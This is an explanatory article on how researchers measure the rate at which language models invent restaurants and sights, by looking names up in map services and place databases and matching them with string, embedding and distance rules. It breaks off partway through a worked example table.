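# Checking places named by language models against map services: fail rates and grounding in real databases

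## What an invented place is and how a map can expose it

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer many questions about where to eat, what to see and how to plan a trip. Their answers sometimes include invented places, which are restaurants, sights or route stops that never existed. Researchers look for these by searching for each name in a map service or a database of places and counting the names without an acceptable record. The fail rate is that count as a percentage of all the places the model named.

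### Two cases, in Peru and Tasmania

Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, founder of Evolution Treks Peru, was preparing for a trek in the Andes when he overheard two tourists planning to hike on their own to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which does not exist. They showed him a screenshot with a confident, colorful description. He told the BBC, whose report also appears as QOSHE's *AI is sending people to places that don't exist* (2025), that the name combines two places unrelated to the description. One tourist had paid nearly $160 to get to a rural road near Mollepata, with no guide and nothing to find there. Gongora Meza thought the mistake could have killed them, since hikers who follow such advice may end up at 4,000 meters without oxygen or a phone signal.

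All of this rests on one witness. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1636* (2026), an entry in a public catalog of AI failures, therefore describes the text's AI origin as "purported" and the developers' role as "alleged". It uses 29 September 2025 as a placeholder because the actual date is unknown. Of the four reports in the entry, one is the BBC article, one is its Brazilian version and one comes from Gongora Meza's company. It is also uncertain which tool the tourists used. The BBC inserted ChatGPT in square brackets, as an example, when it quoted Gongora Meza.

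The Tasmanian case is better documented. In July 2025 the tour operator Tasmania Tours posted an article on the island's best hot springs that included "Weldborough Hot Springs", described as a peaceful spot in the forests of the northeast. Ralphs (2026), in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, describes screenshots of the page, which the company has since deleted. The company had outsourced its marketing, and the post went live while the owner was abroad. He admitted that "our AI has messed up completely". Kristy Probert, who owns the hotel in Weldborough, began to get puzzling phone calls in September, and these grew to about five a day, with two or three people turning up at the door. Saueurs, in *How an AI-generated travel website sent tourists to a non-existent hot spring*, reports that one party of 24 drivers made a detour for the springs,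 and that the article listed the springs alongside the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs. Neither journalist identifies the model or the prompt, so it is unclear how much the marketing firm contributed to the error.

### Why a plausible name needs no place behind it

Both names have real parts. Weldborough is a real town, and many towns have hot springs named after them. Language models learn this kind of pattern. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes the basic training step as learning to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. After "the best hot springs in Tasmania include", the name of a Tasmanian town followed by "Hot Springs" is a likely continuation because that pattern is common in writing about hot springs. The training step doesn't include checking whether the springs exist. A name's probability reflects how well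 it fits with other text, so a model can assign a high probability to the name of a place that doesn't exist.

The usual term for the result is hallucination, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define as a plausible falsehood. They also show why it is hard to avoid. They divide all plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and then treat the model as a classifier: a string counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. They test this classifier on an even mix of true training text and random errors. Writing err for the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv for the classifier's rate of mistakes (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), they prove that

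err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures miscalibration and should be small after ordinary pretraining. In words, if the model's probabilities do not separate true statements from false ones, the model will produce false ones, even when every sentence in its training data was true.

Their standard example is birthdays. No pattern connects a person to a date, and each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Extending this to cafés is a small inference. A café's name gives almost no evidence of whether the café exists, and for every real name it is easy to make up dozens that sound just as plausible. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had a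 model write plausible names of non-existent places as wrong answers for a quiz, then removed any that turned out to be real. The remaining names included the "Silver Spoon Cafe" in Beijing.

Unlike a question about a birthday, a request for restaurants has many right answers, and a model can fall back on famous ones. Invention should therefore be most common where little has been written. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in the training data, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work in which false continuations become more probable than correct ones when the correct facts are rare or inconsistently worded. The evidence on restaurants is consistent with this. Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models about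 304 neighborhoods in five US cities and found more unmatched names in neighborhoods with fewer visits and fewer Yelp reviews.

Later training does not necessarily remove the habit. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. A prompt can also encourage guessing. Chen and colleagues instructed their models to return exactly ten restaurants for each neighborhood, so a model with only six well-supported names would still have to supply four more.

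### Five errors about places

Inventing a place, such as Weldborough Hot Springs, is one kind of error. Recommending a place that has permanently closed is another, and it needs a different remedy. In *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) tested four assistants on cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali and counted 93 recommendations of 14 permanently closed establishments.

A model can also put a real place in the wrong location. The BBC article, as copied on QOSHE, reports that the travel assistant Layla for a time told users that Beijing had an Eiffel Tower. The same article describes a couple who got wrong details about a real place. They followed ChatGPT's advice to climb Mount Misen in Japan for the sunset and take the ropeway down. ChatGPT had told them the ropeway ran until 17:30, but it had already stopped, and they were stuck at the top.

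The last error is to leave a real place out. Of the 4,776 venues in Pitenin's census of the two Balinese areas, 85.6% never came up as a recommendation from any of the four assistants. Whether this is an error at all depends on the question. Any answer with a handful of names omits nearly everything, and no single omission is a mistake; the pattern shows only over many answers and against a complete list. (The company that funded and ran the study, Norly, sells tools for improving visibility in AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in this figure.)

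Wang and colleagues classify errors slightly differently. In their scheme, a model can fabricate or omit a place, fabricate or omit a relation between places, or confuse an attribute such as a category or a length. Placing the Eiffel Tower in Beijing would be a fabricated relation. Closed places have no category of their own, although the difference between a closed place and an invented one matters considerably when checking answers, because a closed café may well still have a record on the map.

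### Map services, place records and two kinds of lookup

A map service, such as Google Places or, in China, Amap, returns place records in response to a query. Each record describes one location that people can visit, called a place of interest or POI, and typically includes an identifier, a name, an address, coordinates and a category. Researchers can also download and search a whole database. Foursquare has released an open one with more than 100 million places worldwide and promised monthly updates. Its *Places OS Data Schemas* lists the fields, which include a unique identifier, the business name, and latitude and longitude. Overture Maps, a Linux Foundation project, offers another open database, which covers businesses, landmarks and attractions in roughly 2,300 categories, according to its *Places Guide*. A study's reference database is the collection it uses to decide which places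 exist.

The two main ways to query a map service are place search and geocoding. Place search takes a name or a description and returns candidate records. Google's manual for one such service, *Text Search (New)*, gives "pizza in New York" as a sample query, and the service returns places in order of estimated relevance. Geocoding turns an address into coordinates; the example in Google's *Get Started with the Geocoding API v4* is 1600 Amphitheatre Parkway in Mountain View, California. As early as 2016, Google advised developers to use geocoding for complete postal addresses and place search for queries that include business names. The distinction matters when checking a model's output because a geocoder given "Weldborough Hot Springs, Tasmania" could return the coordinates of Weldborough, and a careless checker would take the town's position as evidence that the springs exist.

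### Why places suit automatic checking

A program can check whether the springs in the Weldborough article exist by searching a database for their name, which takes a fraction of a second and can be repeated for a hundred thousand other names. It is harder to check whether hikers love the springs, which would take a survey, or whether they are a "tranquil haven", which is a matter of taste. Coordinates provide a second test of existence, since a restaurant with the right name in the wrong city is probably a different restaurant.

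Public registers of places have the further advantage of covering obscure ones. Tests of factual accuracy need known correct answers, which are often unavailable at scale for rare or specialized concepts, according to *PhantomBench*. A map database has a record even of the corner café that hardly anyone has written about, so it can be used to check answers on the obscure subjects where models are most likely to invent things.

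These registers are incomplete and not fully up to date. One business in four opens, closes or moves each year, according to Overture Maps' *Keeping Overture Places Fresh with Combined Signals* (2026), and a place that opened last month may have no record yet. An unmatched place, one for which the check found no acceptable record, may therefore be invented or real, and further evidence is needed to tell which. In Weldborough that evidence came from the owner of the local hotel.

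### The check in outline

The check consists of extraction, lookup, matching and counting. Extraction turns an answer into a list of names. This is easy when the prompt asked for ten names and nothing else, but Pitenin's assistants replied in ordinary prose, so Pitenin needed another language model to extract the names. In the lookup, a program sends each name to a place search, usually with the city, or compares it with a downloaded database. Matching decides whether any result is the place the model named. For Weldborough Hot Springs, a search might well return the Weldborough Hotel or the Hastings thermal springs, because both share words with the query. A strict rule would reject both and leave the name unmatched, while a lenient rule would accept one, and the invented springs would pass as real. Counting then gives the fail rate, which is the share of named places left unmatched. Chen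 and colleagues record every unmatched name as a hallucination, whereas Pitenin investigated the unmatched names on the web and judged only one likely to be invented.

Such a check detects some of the five errors better than others. An invented place should return no match. A closed place may pass unless the program also reads the status field, which Google sets to operational, temporarily closed or permanently closed; Overture Maps has a similar field. The check catches a place in the wrong location only if the lookup or the matching rule takes distance into account. It misses wrong opening hours because the name is correct, and it cannot find omitted places because it starts from the model's own list of names. A low fail rate therefore does not rule out errors that strand people on a mountain.

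### Closed-book and grounded answers

A fail rate also depends on the information available to the model, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the setting. In a closed-book answer, the model has only what it learned in training. Grounding means tying the output to records or documents outside the model, e.g., through web search or a list of real places in the prompt. Chen and colleagues' closed-book prompt gave the city, the neighborhood with its coordinates and a search radius of five kilometers, but no information about which restaurants exist there. They also ran one model, GPT-6 Luna, with web search. In a further experiment, every prompt included a list of 100 real venues with their addresses, and the model had to pick ten. On average, 31.1% of the names were unmatched in the closed-book setting and practically none with the list.

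All four assistants Pitenin tested had web search, and they recommended closed venues far more often than invented ones. Pitenin attributes this to reviews and blog posts that stay online after a café closes, which the assistants continue to retrieve. Web search bases answers on documents that can be out of date or false. While the Tasmania Tours article was online, an assistant with web search could have recommended Weldborough Hot Springs and cited the article as its source.

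## From a generated answer to a map query

A place search takes a short query, but an assistant's answer may run to several paragraphs, so the checking program must first pick out the place names. Any place it misses is left out of the fail rate. If it mistakes another phrase for a place, the map service will usually have no record of it, and the phrase will count as a failure even though the model invented nothing.

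### Turning prose into a list of names

The easiest way to get a list of places is to ask the model for structured output, which is text in a fixed format with labeled fields, such as name and address. The format is usually JSON, and many providers can force a model to follow a schema, which specifies the permitted fields. A program can then read the names directly. However, the schema controls only the form, so the name field may still contain a description such as "a quiet café near the temple". The format may also change the behavior under test, since a model that would have left out the address in conversation may provide one to fill the field.

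A second model can extract venues from ordinary prose. Pitenin gave every answer to Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, with a strict JSON schema and a schema-free prompt as a fallback. For each venue, Haiku recorded the name as written, its position in the answer, and whether the assistant recommended it, only mentioned it or advised against it. A venue the assistant advises against isn't a recommendation, but it could still be invented, so whether to keep it depends on what the study measures.

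The extractor should copy each name as written, because it has its own knowledge of places and could correct the assistant's mistakes. Ubud, one of the two Balinese areas, has a popular café called Seniman Coffee. If an assistant wrote "Seniman Tea House" and the extractor silently corrected it, the assistant would get credit for a name it got wrong. The extractor should also keep branch names. *MAPS* (Ruan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates place databases from street photographs and stores the branch in its own field, such as "Times Square" in "McDonald's (Times Square)". If an extractor kept only "McDonald's", the name would match a place in almost any large city.

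After the extraction, Pitenin applied fixed rules that removed 259 mentions, or 2.0% of the total. These were coworking or convenience-store brands, bare categories, platforms that the extractor had mistaken for venues, and duplicates within one answer. Assistants often name a café in a list and again in the closing advice, which would give it double weight. A simple text comparison finds only identical names, so "Seniman" and "Seniman Coffee" may remain separate until the matching step assigns both to the same record.

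Other entries name no checkable place. In *ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models planned trips to Philadelphia from a supplied set of businesses, and a model then extracted the places from each plan. Some plans contained suggestions such as "Wandering around the south city", or nothing for a planned activity. The benchmark counts these plans under "Missing Information" and uses a separate measure, "Out of Pool", for plans that include a place outside the supplied data. The distinction makes sense because a vague suggestion is unhelpful but isn't an invention. The treatment of vague entries can also change the fail rate considerably. Suppose an itinerary has 20 entries, 4 of them vague, and 2 of the other 16 have no record. The fail rate is 12.5% if the program drops the vague entries and 30% if it counts them as failures.

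### How accurate the Bali extractor was

An extractor's accuracy is described by precision, the share of extracted names that are correct, and recall, the share of names in the text that the extractor found. To measure both, Pitenin drew a sample of 95 answers and had a second model, with its own prompt, label them without seeing the extractor's output. The two outputs differed on 40 answers, and a person settled each of these using written rules. One answer was excluded because the annotator disclosed a breach of independence during setup.

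Precision was 97.6% and recall 99.1%, but only 79 of the remaining 94 answers (84.0%) passed a stricter test, which requires everything in an answer to be right. The pass rate is lower because answers contained between five and six venues on average, and each venue was another chance for an error. If errors were independent, these precision and recall rates would leave about 83% of answers free of errors.

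Pitenin then added filtering rules for the kinds of errors found in the sample, and the strict figure rose to 91.5%. The rules target classes of errors rather than individual names, which limits the risk of tailoring them to the sample. However, the second score was measured on the same answers used to develop the rules, and it would probably be somewhat lower on new ones. The remaining errors included five missed venues mentioned only in passing and a variety of coffee mistaken for a café. The study's plan, published in advance, required at least 95% accuracy but did not specify whether this meant names or whole answers. The extractor meets the requirement for names but not for whole answers, and Pitenin reports both results.

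Another reason to treat the figures as slightly optimistic is that the person reviewed only the answers on which the models disagreed, so an error that both models made would have gone unnoticed. Such errors matter more when the effect being measured is small. At 97.6% precision, false extractions could add up to 2.4 percentage points to a fail rate. That is small compared with the 31.1% that Chen and colleagues measured in closed-book answers, but about thirty times the share of mentions that Pitenin judged likely to be invented (0.08%). A study of rare inventions therefore has to inspect the unmatched names individually.

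### Building the query

Along with the place's name, the program can send the map service the city, the address, coordinates with a search radius, and a language.

An example in Google's *Autocomplete (New)*, the manual for a service that suggests places as a user types, shows how much the city can matter. The query is "Amoeba", with a circle of five kilometers around a point in San Francisco. A program can use the circle as a bias, which favors places inside it, or as a restriction, which excludes places outside it. With the bias, the results include the record shop Amoeba Music on Haight Street in San Francisco and its branch on Telegraph Avenue in Berkeley, across the bay. The restriction would exclude the Berkeley branch. If a model had recommended that branch, a search with the bias would confirm that it exists, but a search with the restriction would leave it unmatched or, worse, match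 it to the shop on Haight Street.

The name of a city can also be ambiguous. In Google's *Geocoding request and response*, a query for "Toledo" returns the city in Ohio by default and the one in Spain when the region is set to Spain. A program that centered its search on Ohio would miss nearly every restaurant in the Spanish city, and the resulting fail rate would not measure the model's accuracy.

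In place search, Google lets a program restrict results to an area only for categorical queries, such as "Restaurants in New York". For a query with a particular name, the program can only bias results toward an area, with a radius of up to 50 kilometers, and must then compare the returned coordinates with the intended city itself. Google also lists queries for which the service is not intended. One is "Tesco near Dallas, Texas", which combines a business with a location where it has no branches. A check sends this kind of query whenever a model has invented a branch, so the response may be unpredictable in the cases that matter most. The list also includes historical and unofficial names, so a check may miss a real restaurant if the model uses its old name or nickname.

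Adding more detail can make the search worse. Google advises against putting several places, roads or cities into one query, such as "Market Street San Francisco San Jose Airport". A model may also give a real café a made-up address, which could keep the search from finding the right record. It seems safer to search by name and city and save the address for the matching step. The language setting only slightly affects which places Google returns and in what order. It matters more in the matching step, because Google returns the closest available name when a place has none in the requested language, and the program may then have to compare an English name with a Chinese one.

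Some systems have a model write the query, which adds another source of error. In *CRAFT*, Elmahallawy and Eldawy (2026) built a route planner in which a model converts a free-text request into a structured query. They point out that a model asked for "a Thai restaurant" might make up a plausible category, or a restaurant that is missing from the data, and the search would then return nothing. To address this, they first put the database's actual categories and attributes into the prompt. To check whether a place exists, an ordinary program can build the query from the extracted name and city, so an empty response can't be caused by a second model's error.

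The request must also list the fields that Google should return, because there is no default set. Pitenin found that the requests that added 70 venues to the census by name had omitted the field for opening hours. These venues were in the census largely because an assistant had recommended them, so the missing data made it look as if listing opening hours reduced a venue's chance of being recommended. The status field, which shows whether a place has closed, is just as easy to omit.

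### What the four types of lookup return

Place search returns up to 20 candidates per page. Google lists no field that marks a result as inexact, so the program must determine whether the first candidate is the right place or only the most similar one. Google also doesn't guarantee the same list for identical requests, so a borderline name could match one day and not the next.

According to Google's *Nearby Search (New)*, a nearby search takes one or more types of place and a circle, and returns at most 20 places inside the circle, by default the most popular ones. It has no field for a name; Google dropped the keyword option of the older version and refers developers to place search. This makes it a poor way to check a single café, which could be missing from the response because 20 others are more popular, but a good way to compile a reference database. Pitenin used it to list the venues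 in the two areas of Bali. Whenever a circle returned exactly 20 places, there could be more, so the program split it into four circles of half the radius, down to a minimum radius of 130 meters. This took 760 requests. Searches by name then added venues that Google lists under other types, such as hotel restaurants and coworking cafés.

Autocomplete matches fragments, so Google can suggest a restaurant named "Sicilian Pizza Kitchen" from "Sicilian piz" and a search area in San Francisco. This is useful when a person picks the intended place from the list, but a program that accepts the top suggestion may treat an invented name as real because it begins like a real one. Autocomplete is better used as a second attempt for misspelled names, with strict matching afterwards.

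When Google's geocoder finds only part of an address, its response may include a flag called partial_match. In the manual's example, "Hillpar St" in Bristol returns both Henry Street and Henrietta Street. The flag appears most often when a street does not exist in the given town, so it is a useful warning, but it does not reliably mean that the result is wrong. In another of Google's examples, a search for "High St, Hastings" limited to the United Kingdom correctly returns the High Street in Hastings, but the flag is still set.

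A geocoder may also return nothing, with the status ZERO_RESULTS. When Google can't find an address, it considers this better than returning a partial result, such as the suburb alone. Other providers prefer to return a partial result. According to MapTiler's *Tuning Geocoding Searches* (2026), its geocoder looks for the exact address first, then falls back to the middle of the street, the city, the region and finally the country. With such a service, a query for an invented café on an invented street in Lyon would still return valid coordinates, those of Lyon.

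### Why a response is not proof

Counting any response as a success would make the fail rate far too low, so the program has to check what kind of result came back. Google's geocoder gives each result a type, such as "street_address" or "locality" (a town), and a level of precision, from "ROOFTOP" to "APPROXIMATE". If a query for a restaurant returns a "locality", the program has found only the town.

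The same error can affect later checks when researchers use map queries to build a database. *ITINERA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to extract places from travel posts on social media, then gets their locations from map services. If such a system accepted a town's coordinates for a café, it would add the café to its database, and a later check against that database would confirm the café.

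A correct match can still be out of date. Besides the status field, Google has fields for places that have moved, and it leaves out businesses that haven't opened yet unless the request includes them. A stored identifier can also later stop working. Google then returns the code NOT_FOUND, which according to its *Place IDs* can mean that the business closed or moved, or that Google updated its database. Because the code doesn't prove that the business closed, it is a reason to search again.

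An empty response can be just as misleading. Google's geocoder has separate codes for an exhausted quota, a rejected request and a server error, none of which indicates whether the place exists. A program that treats every response without results as a missing place would report a sudden rise in invented places when its quota ran out.

### The databases behind the lookups

Every lookup depends on a reference database, and the main ones differ in ways that affect the result.

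| Database | Origin | Coverage | Updates | Identifier | Storing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Places | Google | Businesses and sights worldwide | Continuous | Place ID; may change | IDs without limit, coordinates for 30 days |
| Amap | Alibaba | Strongest in mainland China | Continuous | Amap's own ID | Commercial terms |
| OpenStreetMap | Volunteers | Worldwide, uneven | Continuous, with dated copies | Element number; may change when someone redraws a place | Allowed with attribution; public derived databases must stay open |
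| Foursquare Open Source Places | Foursquare | Over 100 million places worldwide | Monthly releases | Foursquare's own ID | Allowed under an open license |
| Overture Maps | Linux Foundation project that merges several sources | Businesses, landmarks and attractions worldwide | Monthly releases | ID designed to persist across releases | Allowed under open licenses |
| Wikidata | Volunteers | Mainly notable sights, few ordinary cafés | Continuous, with dated copies | Item number; merged items redirect | Allowed without conditions |

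Wikidata is a reasonable choice for museums and monuments, but it would leave most real neighborhood restaurants unmatched. Amap is the obvious candidate for Chinese cities, but its coordinates follow China's official system, which shifts positions by up to several hundred meters relative to GPS. A program that accepts only records within 100 meters would reject correct matches unless it converts the coordinates first.

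Two large commercial databases can differ considerably in the places they list. After correcting for duplicates, stale entries and matching errors, Pitenin estimated that only about half of the recently updated Foursquare records in the two Balinese areas had a counterpart in the census built from Google Places.

Keeping a map database current takes a lot of work. During the pandemic, Google used an automated voice system to call businesses in nine countries and confirm details such as opening hours, and it used machine learning to identify hours that were probably wrong. Ruan and colleagues describe a system, deployed by the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, that works from dashboard-camera photographs. It reads the shop signs, retrieves nearby records with similar names, addresses or phone numbers, and decides whether to match the sign to an existing record, create a new one or discard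 the observation. It made the right decision in 84.8% of cases. The errors presumably include duplicate records for shops. A place in Google's database may also have several IDs.

The system never deletes a record. Ruan and colleagues explain that a shop's absence from one photograph is weak evidence that it has closed, so confirming a closure would take several images from different times. Adding a shop takes only one photograph. This difference helps explain why a database can take much longer to remove a closed place than to add a new one.

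### Storing results and repeating a study

A map service's terms determine what researchers can keep and publish. Google's terms of June 2, 2026, since superseded, allowed customers outside the European Economic Area to store place IDs, and to keep coordinates from Google Places for up to 30 days (Google, 2026). The terms for Google Places gave no comparable permission for names, addresses or business status. They also prohibited using the results with a non-Google map, so a study could not plot its matches on OpenStreetMap.

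A second team repeating a check a year later can get the model's answers, the queries and the IDs of the accepted records from the first team. Google recommends refreshing IDs older than 12 months, which is free, and storing the original request in case an ID has become obsolete. But an ID retrieves only the current record, not the version the first team saw. Unmatched names are a bigger problem because they have no ID. The second team can only search for them again, and if one now has a match, the team can't easily tell whether the place has opened since, Google has added a missing record or the search returned a different list. The material Pitenin released reflects these limits, as it includes the queries, the code and figures derived for each venue, but not the raw content from the platforms.

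Open databases avoid most of this. A team can name the exact release it used and keep a copy, and anyone with the same release, answers and code should get the same fail rate. But a fixed release goes out of date, and places that opened after it will count as unmatched. One compromise is to use Google Places for the main result and an open release for a second figure that others can reproduce. The second figure will be higher where the open release lacks real places that Google lists. Names that match only in Google Places are good candidates for checking by hand.

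## Deciding whether a name and a map record are the same place

The strictest matching rule accepts a map record only if its name is identical to the generated one. This rule would reject the Weldborough Hotel as a match for the invented hot springs, but it would also reject a real "Café Élan" that the model wrote as "Cafe Elan". Most rules therefore score how similar each record is to the generated name and accept the highest-scoring record if its score reaches a threshold. These rules can still fail to match a real place (a missed match), which raises the fail rate, or accept an invented place or the wrong one (a false match), which lowers it.

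Anyone who merges two map databases has to decide whether a shop in one is the same as a shop in the other. *Conflating point of interest (POI) data* (2023), a review of 41 studies, explains that one kind of evidence is not enough, because matching by name alone would merge all the branches of McDonald's and matching by location alone would merge neighboring shops in a plaza. Checking a language model's answer is harder because the answer often contains only a name, and the place may have no record anywhere, so even the most similar record can be wrong.

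### Preparing the names

Before comparing names, a program normalizes them by removing differences that don't matter. Chen and colleagues put both names in lower case, delete punctuation, and replace "&" with "and". This makes "Joe's Bar & Grill" and "joes bar and grill" identical.

A small fault can make a matcher miss a whole class of real names. *Who Gets Named* (2026), an audit of the people whom language models mention, used a matcher that recognized only unaccented English letters at the start of a name, so names beginning with letters such as Š or Ł could never match. A restaurant check with this fault would report every "Élan" as missing.

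Pitenin also removed generic words, such as "café", and geographic ones, such as "Ubud", and compared the distinctive words that remained. "Seniman Coffee Ubud" becomes "seniman", so the name still matches if a model leaves out "Coffee". The review of place matching describes a method that instead labels the role of each word and gives the roles different weights. In "Hilton Garden Inn New York", "Hilton Garden" is the proper name, "Inn" the common name and "New York" the place name. Removing words entirely would leave nothing to compare in a name like "Weldborough Hot Springs", which is just a town plus a common noun.

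### Comparing letters and words

The most common measure of similarity between names is edit distance. In its usual form, the Levenshtein distance, it is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one name into the other. Because longer names leave room for more differences, programs usually normalize it to a scale from 0 to 100:

s(a, b) = 100 · (1 − lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|))

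where lev(a, b) is the edit distance and |a| is the number of characters in a. "Weldborough Hot Springs" has 23 characters and "Weldborough Hotel" 17. Turning the first into the second takes 8 edits, so their similarity is 100 · (1 − 8/23), or about 65. Most published thresholds would reject the hotel.

Edit distance gives every letter equal weight, which is often wrong for names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) gives an example using a related measure that runs from 0 to 1. "Robert" and "Roberta", who are probably two people, score 0.97, while "Robert" and "Bob", who may be the same person, score 0.50.

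Edit distance also penalizes differences in word order, as in "Lantern Café" and "Café Lantern". Token-based measures avoid this by splitting names into words. SeatGeek's widely used software library *TheFuzz* offers several. Its token sort ratio puts the words in alphabetical order before comparing them. Its token set ratio also ignores repeated words and gives 100 if one name contains all the words of the other. The library also has a partial ratio, which compares the shorter name with the most similar stretch of the longer one.

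The choice among these measures can decide whether a name and a record count as a match. The record for the town of Weldborough scores 48 against "Weldborough Hot Springs" by the formula above, but 100 by the token set ratio or the partial ratio. Even the library's plain ratio gives 97 when comparing "this is a test" with "this is a test!", while the formula gives 93, because the plain ratio divides by the combined length of the two texts. A threshold therefore means little unless a study also names the measure.

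### Comparing meanings

Another approach turns each name into a vector, i.e., a list of numbers, and measures the angle between the vectors. The cosine similarity of vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. In the simplest case, each word has its own entry, with a 1 if the name contains it and a 0 otherwise. "Seniman" and "Seniman Coffee" then have a cosine of 0.71, and "Seniman Coffee" and "Lantern Coffee" have 0.50.

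Giving rare words more weight separates these pairs much better. Suppose "coffee" appears in 500 of 5,000 records, while "seniman" and "lantern" each appear in one. A common formula for a word's weight divides the total number of records by the number that contain the word, then takes the natural logarithm. This gives 2.3 for "coffee" and 8.5 for the other two. The first pair's cosine rises to 0.97 and the second's falls to 0.07. This works much like Pitenin's removal of generic words, but doesn't require a list of them.

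Neither version can detect that "road" and "street" are related. Programs can detect this with embeddings, which are vectors from a neural network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Embeddings help most when the spellings of two names have little in common. Dasanaike linked place names in other scripts, such as the Japanese name of the Polish town of Trzebinia, to their English forms. A method that combines embeddings with spelling comparisons found many of the correct matches, while two established tools that rely on shared text found few.

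But names with similar meanings don't always refer to the same place. "Golden Lantern" and "Silver Lantern" are close in meaning but may be two different restaurants. Elmahallawy and Eldawy measured this weakness on a slightly different task, matching requests such as "an art museum" to descriptions of places. Embeddings alone found every correct place, but only 43.9% of the places they accepted were correct. When a language model made the final decision, that figure rose to 84.1%, but the system missed a few correct places.

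*Digital gazetteers* (2025), a review of place-name databases, lists methods that range from accepting only exact name matches to combining embeddings of names with distance. Researchers have not settled on a best measure, which is one reason fail rates from different studies are hard to compare.

### Distance and category

If the model gives an address, the program can geocode it and measure the distance to each record. The great-circle distance, the shortest path over the surface of a sphere, is

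d = 2R · arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) )

where φ and λ are the latitudes and longitudes of the two points and R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. A cut-off in degrees is simpler but uneven. One rule in the review of place matching accepts pairs within 0.01 degrees, which is about 1.1 km from north to south but only about 0.8 km from east to west in Chicago.

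The right distance cut-off depends on the kind of place. Morana and colleagues (2014), whom the review cites, considered records within 50 meters for restaurants and 500 meters for parks. A park covers a large area, but each database stores it as a single point, and two databases may put that point at opposite ends of the park.

A program can also compare categories. It would then reject the Weldborough Hotel as a match for a hot spring, even with a lenient rule for names. But databases categorize places differently. In one comparison in the review, Foursquare had 385 categories and Yelp 668, and one database may use "Food" where another uses "Restaurant". A program that requires identical labels will miss real places, so researchers usually map both sets of categories to a common set or measure how closely two categories are related.

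### Four published rules

Four studies that check places from language models combine this evidence in very different ways.

| Study | Records searched | Name | Location | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, 2024 | Amap search results | Fuzzy string matching; threshold not stated | None stated | None stated |
| Elmahallawy and Eldawy, 2026 | Google's place search and geocoding | Exact name, only to break ties | Nearest place within 200 m | Same type |
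| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | SafeGraph and Foursquare records within 5 km of the neighborhood's center | Embedding cosine of at least 0.9 | exp(−d/5 km) of at least 0.135 | Food venues only |
| Pitenin, 2026 | Census of 4,776 venues in two areas | Whole name at least 87 and distinctive words at least 80; or distinctive words at least 90; or distinctive words contained in the record's | Stricter name test for a record in the other area | Food and drink venues only |

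Tang and colleagues searched Amap for every place in a generated itinerary and compared the names with TheFuzz. Their paper gives neither the threshold nor the choice of ratio, and the guide to their released code covers only generating itineraries, not the fail-rate check. These settings can change which matches are accepted. In an example from SeatGeek's documentation, a search for the song "Heroin" in a list of music files returns a different song with a score of 86 under the default measure, and the right one with a score of 61 under the token sort ratio. A threshold of 80 would accept the wrong song under the default measure and reject the right one under the token sort ratio. Another team could therefore follow the paper's description and still get a different fail rate from the same itineraries.

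Elmahallawy and Eldawy matched places almost entirely by location. They asked the model for a name, an address and a type for each stop, and accepted the nearest place of the right type within 200 meters of the given address, whatever its name. This was reasonable because they were scoring routes, and replacing one pharmacy with another around the corner hardly changes the length of a trip. It would be a poor test of whether the named pharmacy exists. In their later error analysis, they checked each stop's name, address and type separately.

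The rule of Chen and colleagues appears to combine names with distance, but the distance condition has no effect. Solving it for d gives

exp(−d/5) ≥ 0.135 ⇔ d ≤ −5 · ln 0.135 ≈ 10.0 km

The distance test excludes no records, because they searched only within 5 km of the neighborhood's center. At 5 km the expression equals 0.37, which is above the 0.135 threshold. They measured distance from the center, not from a location given by the model, because the prompt asked only for names. Matching therefore depends on the cosine threshold of 0.9 and the 5 km boundary. A real restaurant 6 km from the center counts as unmatched even if the model spelled its name perfectly. Their methods section doesn't explain how they chose 0.9.

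Distance does affect which record gets the credit. If several records pass, Chen and colleagues choose the one with the highest value of

0.7 · cos + 0.3 · exp(−d/5)

A record at the center whose name has a cosine similarity of 0.90 scores 0.93. A record with the identical name scores less than that if it is more than about 1.3 km from the center. The rule can therefore match a similar name near the center instead of the identical name farther out. This doesn't change the fail rate, but it could distort the counts of which restaurants the models never mention.

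Pitenin's rule relies on names but has several safeguards. A high score for the whole name isn't enough if the distinctive words differ, so two cafés that share only "Coffee House Ubud" should remain separate. A shorter name can match a longer one that contains it, such as "Seniman" and "Seniman Coffee". A record in the other study area needs a nearly identical name or several distinctive words in common, and if records tie, the rule chooses the one in the same area. Pitenin also added 142 name variants after checking them on the web, including former names and nicknames too different in spelling to match otherwise.

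### Five names under two rules

Suppose a model recommends five restaurants in Lisbon, each with an address, and the reference database covers Lisbon and Porto. The names and distances below are made up. The name rule uses Pitenin's thresholds with the edit similarity defined above, and the location rule comes from Elmahallawy and Eldawy.

| Case | Generated name | Record with the most relevant name | Score: whole name / distinctive words | Name rule | Nearest restaurant to the address | Location rule |
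|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | Marygold Bistro | Marigold Bistro | 93 / 88 | Match, correct | Marigold Bistro, 40 m | Match, correct |
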